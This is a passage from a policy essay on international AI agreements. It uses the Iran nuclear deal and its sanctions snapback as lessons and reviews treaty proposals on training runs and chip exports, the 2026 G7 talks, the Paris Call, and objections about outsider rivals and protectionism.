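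Most of the nuclear sanctions on Iran ended in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that it had removed centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. Relief depended on future limits that inspectors could check, and Iran did not have to confess to its past activities. There was a good case for not requiring a confession, because Iran might have refused any deal that did. But inspectors who don't know what a country did in the past may not know which equipment, documents and specialists it still has.

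In April 2018, Israel displayed documents about Iran's past nuclear work that its agents had taken from a secret archive in Tehran. President Trump cited them on 8 May when he withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He also objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. European governments stayed in the deal, but many of their companies left Iran because they feared losing access to the American market.

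Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above the agreed 3.67 per cent. The IAEA also found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, mostly linked to old work. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Britain, France and Germany then used a clause that made enforcement the default, much like the IAIO's strong version. Any participant could report serious non-performance, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, a vote that any permanent member could veto. The sanctions returned in September 2025, though Russia and China called the move unlawful. Automatic enforcement thus prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but did not guarantee that every country would apply them.

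The case suggests that an AI agreement should offer an amnesty for past training runs that a country declares when it joins, and treat any it conceals as a new violation. Inspectors would then have an account to check, and later revelations would do less damage to the agreement.

It also shows that a country can meet the conditions and still lose what it was promised. In the earlier worked example with permanent exclusion, if there were a 20 per cent chance each year that the gatekeeper would end the arrangement regardless of conduct, a violator's expected loss would fall from 12.4 to 4.6, weakening the threat of exclusion. The value of honest membership would fall from 55 to 25, so fewer countries would join.

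The abandoned chip quotas and the Fable 5 order have given foreign buyers of American AI similar reasons for doubt. French President Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. A fixed notice period or compensation for customers cut off without a finding against them might reassure buyers, but they would still have to trust the United States to honour it.

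### Treaties that control training and chips

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty that would make the continued development of each large model, rather than trade, depend on safety tests. Once a model's training run passed a set amount of computing power, national AI safety institutes would test it at intervals, with access to some or all of its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to pause development. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used.

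This treaty would involve closer scrutiny of companies than the IAIO would, and ideally would cover military models too. But each government would enforce a pause on its own territory. Safety institutes might be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, in which case other members would have to trust a foreign institute's results. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining, but they don't specify what a government would lose if it ignored an adverse finding. They argue that the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective.

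The reviewed proposals also set different thresholds for regulating models, from 10^21 to 10^25 training calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A low threshold would cover many harmless models, while a high one would miss dangerous models as training became more efficient.

An agreement on chips could begin with fewer countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. A country that later complied could regain access.

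Belfield argues that a few suppliers would be enough because many steps in chip production have only one to three companies, nearly all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This concentration partly solves the problem of the small club, since five members could hold most of the supply even if they made up a minority of buyers. The approach would stop working if buyers developed good enough chips of their own or chose to do without the suppliers' chips, as China did with the H200.

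If chips could prove what they had computed, members could check each other directly instead of trusting a foreign regulator. Scholefield and colleagues rank such hardware as the least feasible of four kinds of verification, behind inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial intelligence.

### The G7 talks and the positions of the United States and China

Governments have so far discussed looser arrangements. In June 2026, the Fable 5 order prompted G7 leaders meeting in Evian, France, to consider a "trusted partners" scheme. It would give foreign countries or companies access to advanced American models. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks.

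Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to set standards for testing models. His colleague Chris Lehane told reporters that the standards could become a "pathway" to continued access to the most advanced models, according to Semafor. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for structured access, and for chip and critical-component trade that excluded China, The Indian Express reports.

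Unlike the IAIO, this arrangement would make the United States the main gatekeeper, and its allies would earn access to its models by adopting common standards. An ally would have little power to exclude an American developer that broke those standards, because it would rely on that developer's products. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The board reviews its members' financial rules but cannot force members to change them.

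At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the United States opposed a global regulatory body. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border co-operation, which falls well short of letting foreign auditors judge Chinese regulators. After President Trump met President Xi the next day, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. Such a channel can prevent misunderstandings, but neither country would lose access to anything for not using it.

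Smaller governments went ahead without them. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks.

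The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The six countries produce only about 7 per cent of the world's economic output, so barring outsiders' AI would give them little influence. Three of them belong to the EU and could not normally impose such a ban on their own. The declaration may still be useful if its signatories develop tests that a larger group later adopts.

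### Rivals outside, state help and protectionism

The most serious objection to these plans is that a powerful rival could stay outside and advance quickly while members held back. Trager and colleagues suggest that aligned countries begin on their own and admit others later. This would make it easier to share sensitive information, but outsiders would have less reason to regard the standards as legitimate. Belfield also thinks an agency of US allies is more likely at first than one that includes China. He responds to the charge that his agreement is antagonistic by noting that it would offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the export controls of the time did not.

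These replies are more convincing for China's absence than for the United States'. If the United States stayed out of the IAIO, members would have to bar the American models their own businesses rely on. Few governments would carry out that threat, so for now the plan depends on the United States, which opposes a global regulator.

A government inside the regime could also help its developers cheat. Its regulator might warn a company before an inspection or accept a weak test, especially if the company was important to national security. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO consider intelligence supplied by its members, as the IAEA began to do after secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq in the early 1990s. A register of chips would provide another check, because a country would have to explain why, for example, 50,000 chips were missing. Neither measure would reliably expose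 a skipped safety test. Members could demand direct inspections of companies, but this would give up much of the secrecy that makes it attractive to certify countries instead of companies.

Other governments may suspect that a ban is really meant to protect domestic companies. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade rules allow restrictions necessary to protect life or health, provided they do not discriminate unfairly, and also contain exceptions for essential security. Judges weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure helps, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative exists. Trager and colleagues expect effective controls based on agreed international standards to pass.

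Proving effectiveness could be hard if members can't verify what developers do inside certified countries either. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that lost could appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. The IAIO could reduce some of the suspicion by publishing the reasons for its decisions and, like the Montreal Protocol, exempting outsiders that show they meet the same standards.
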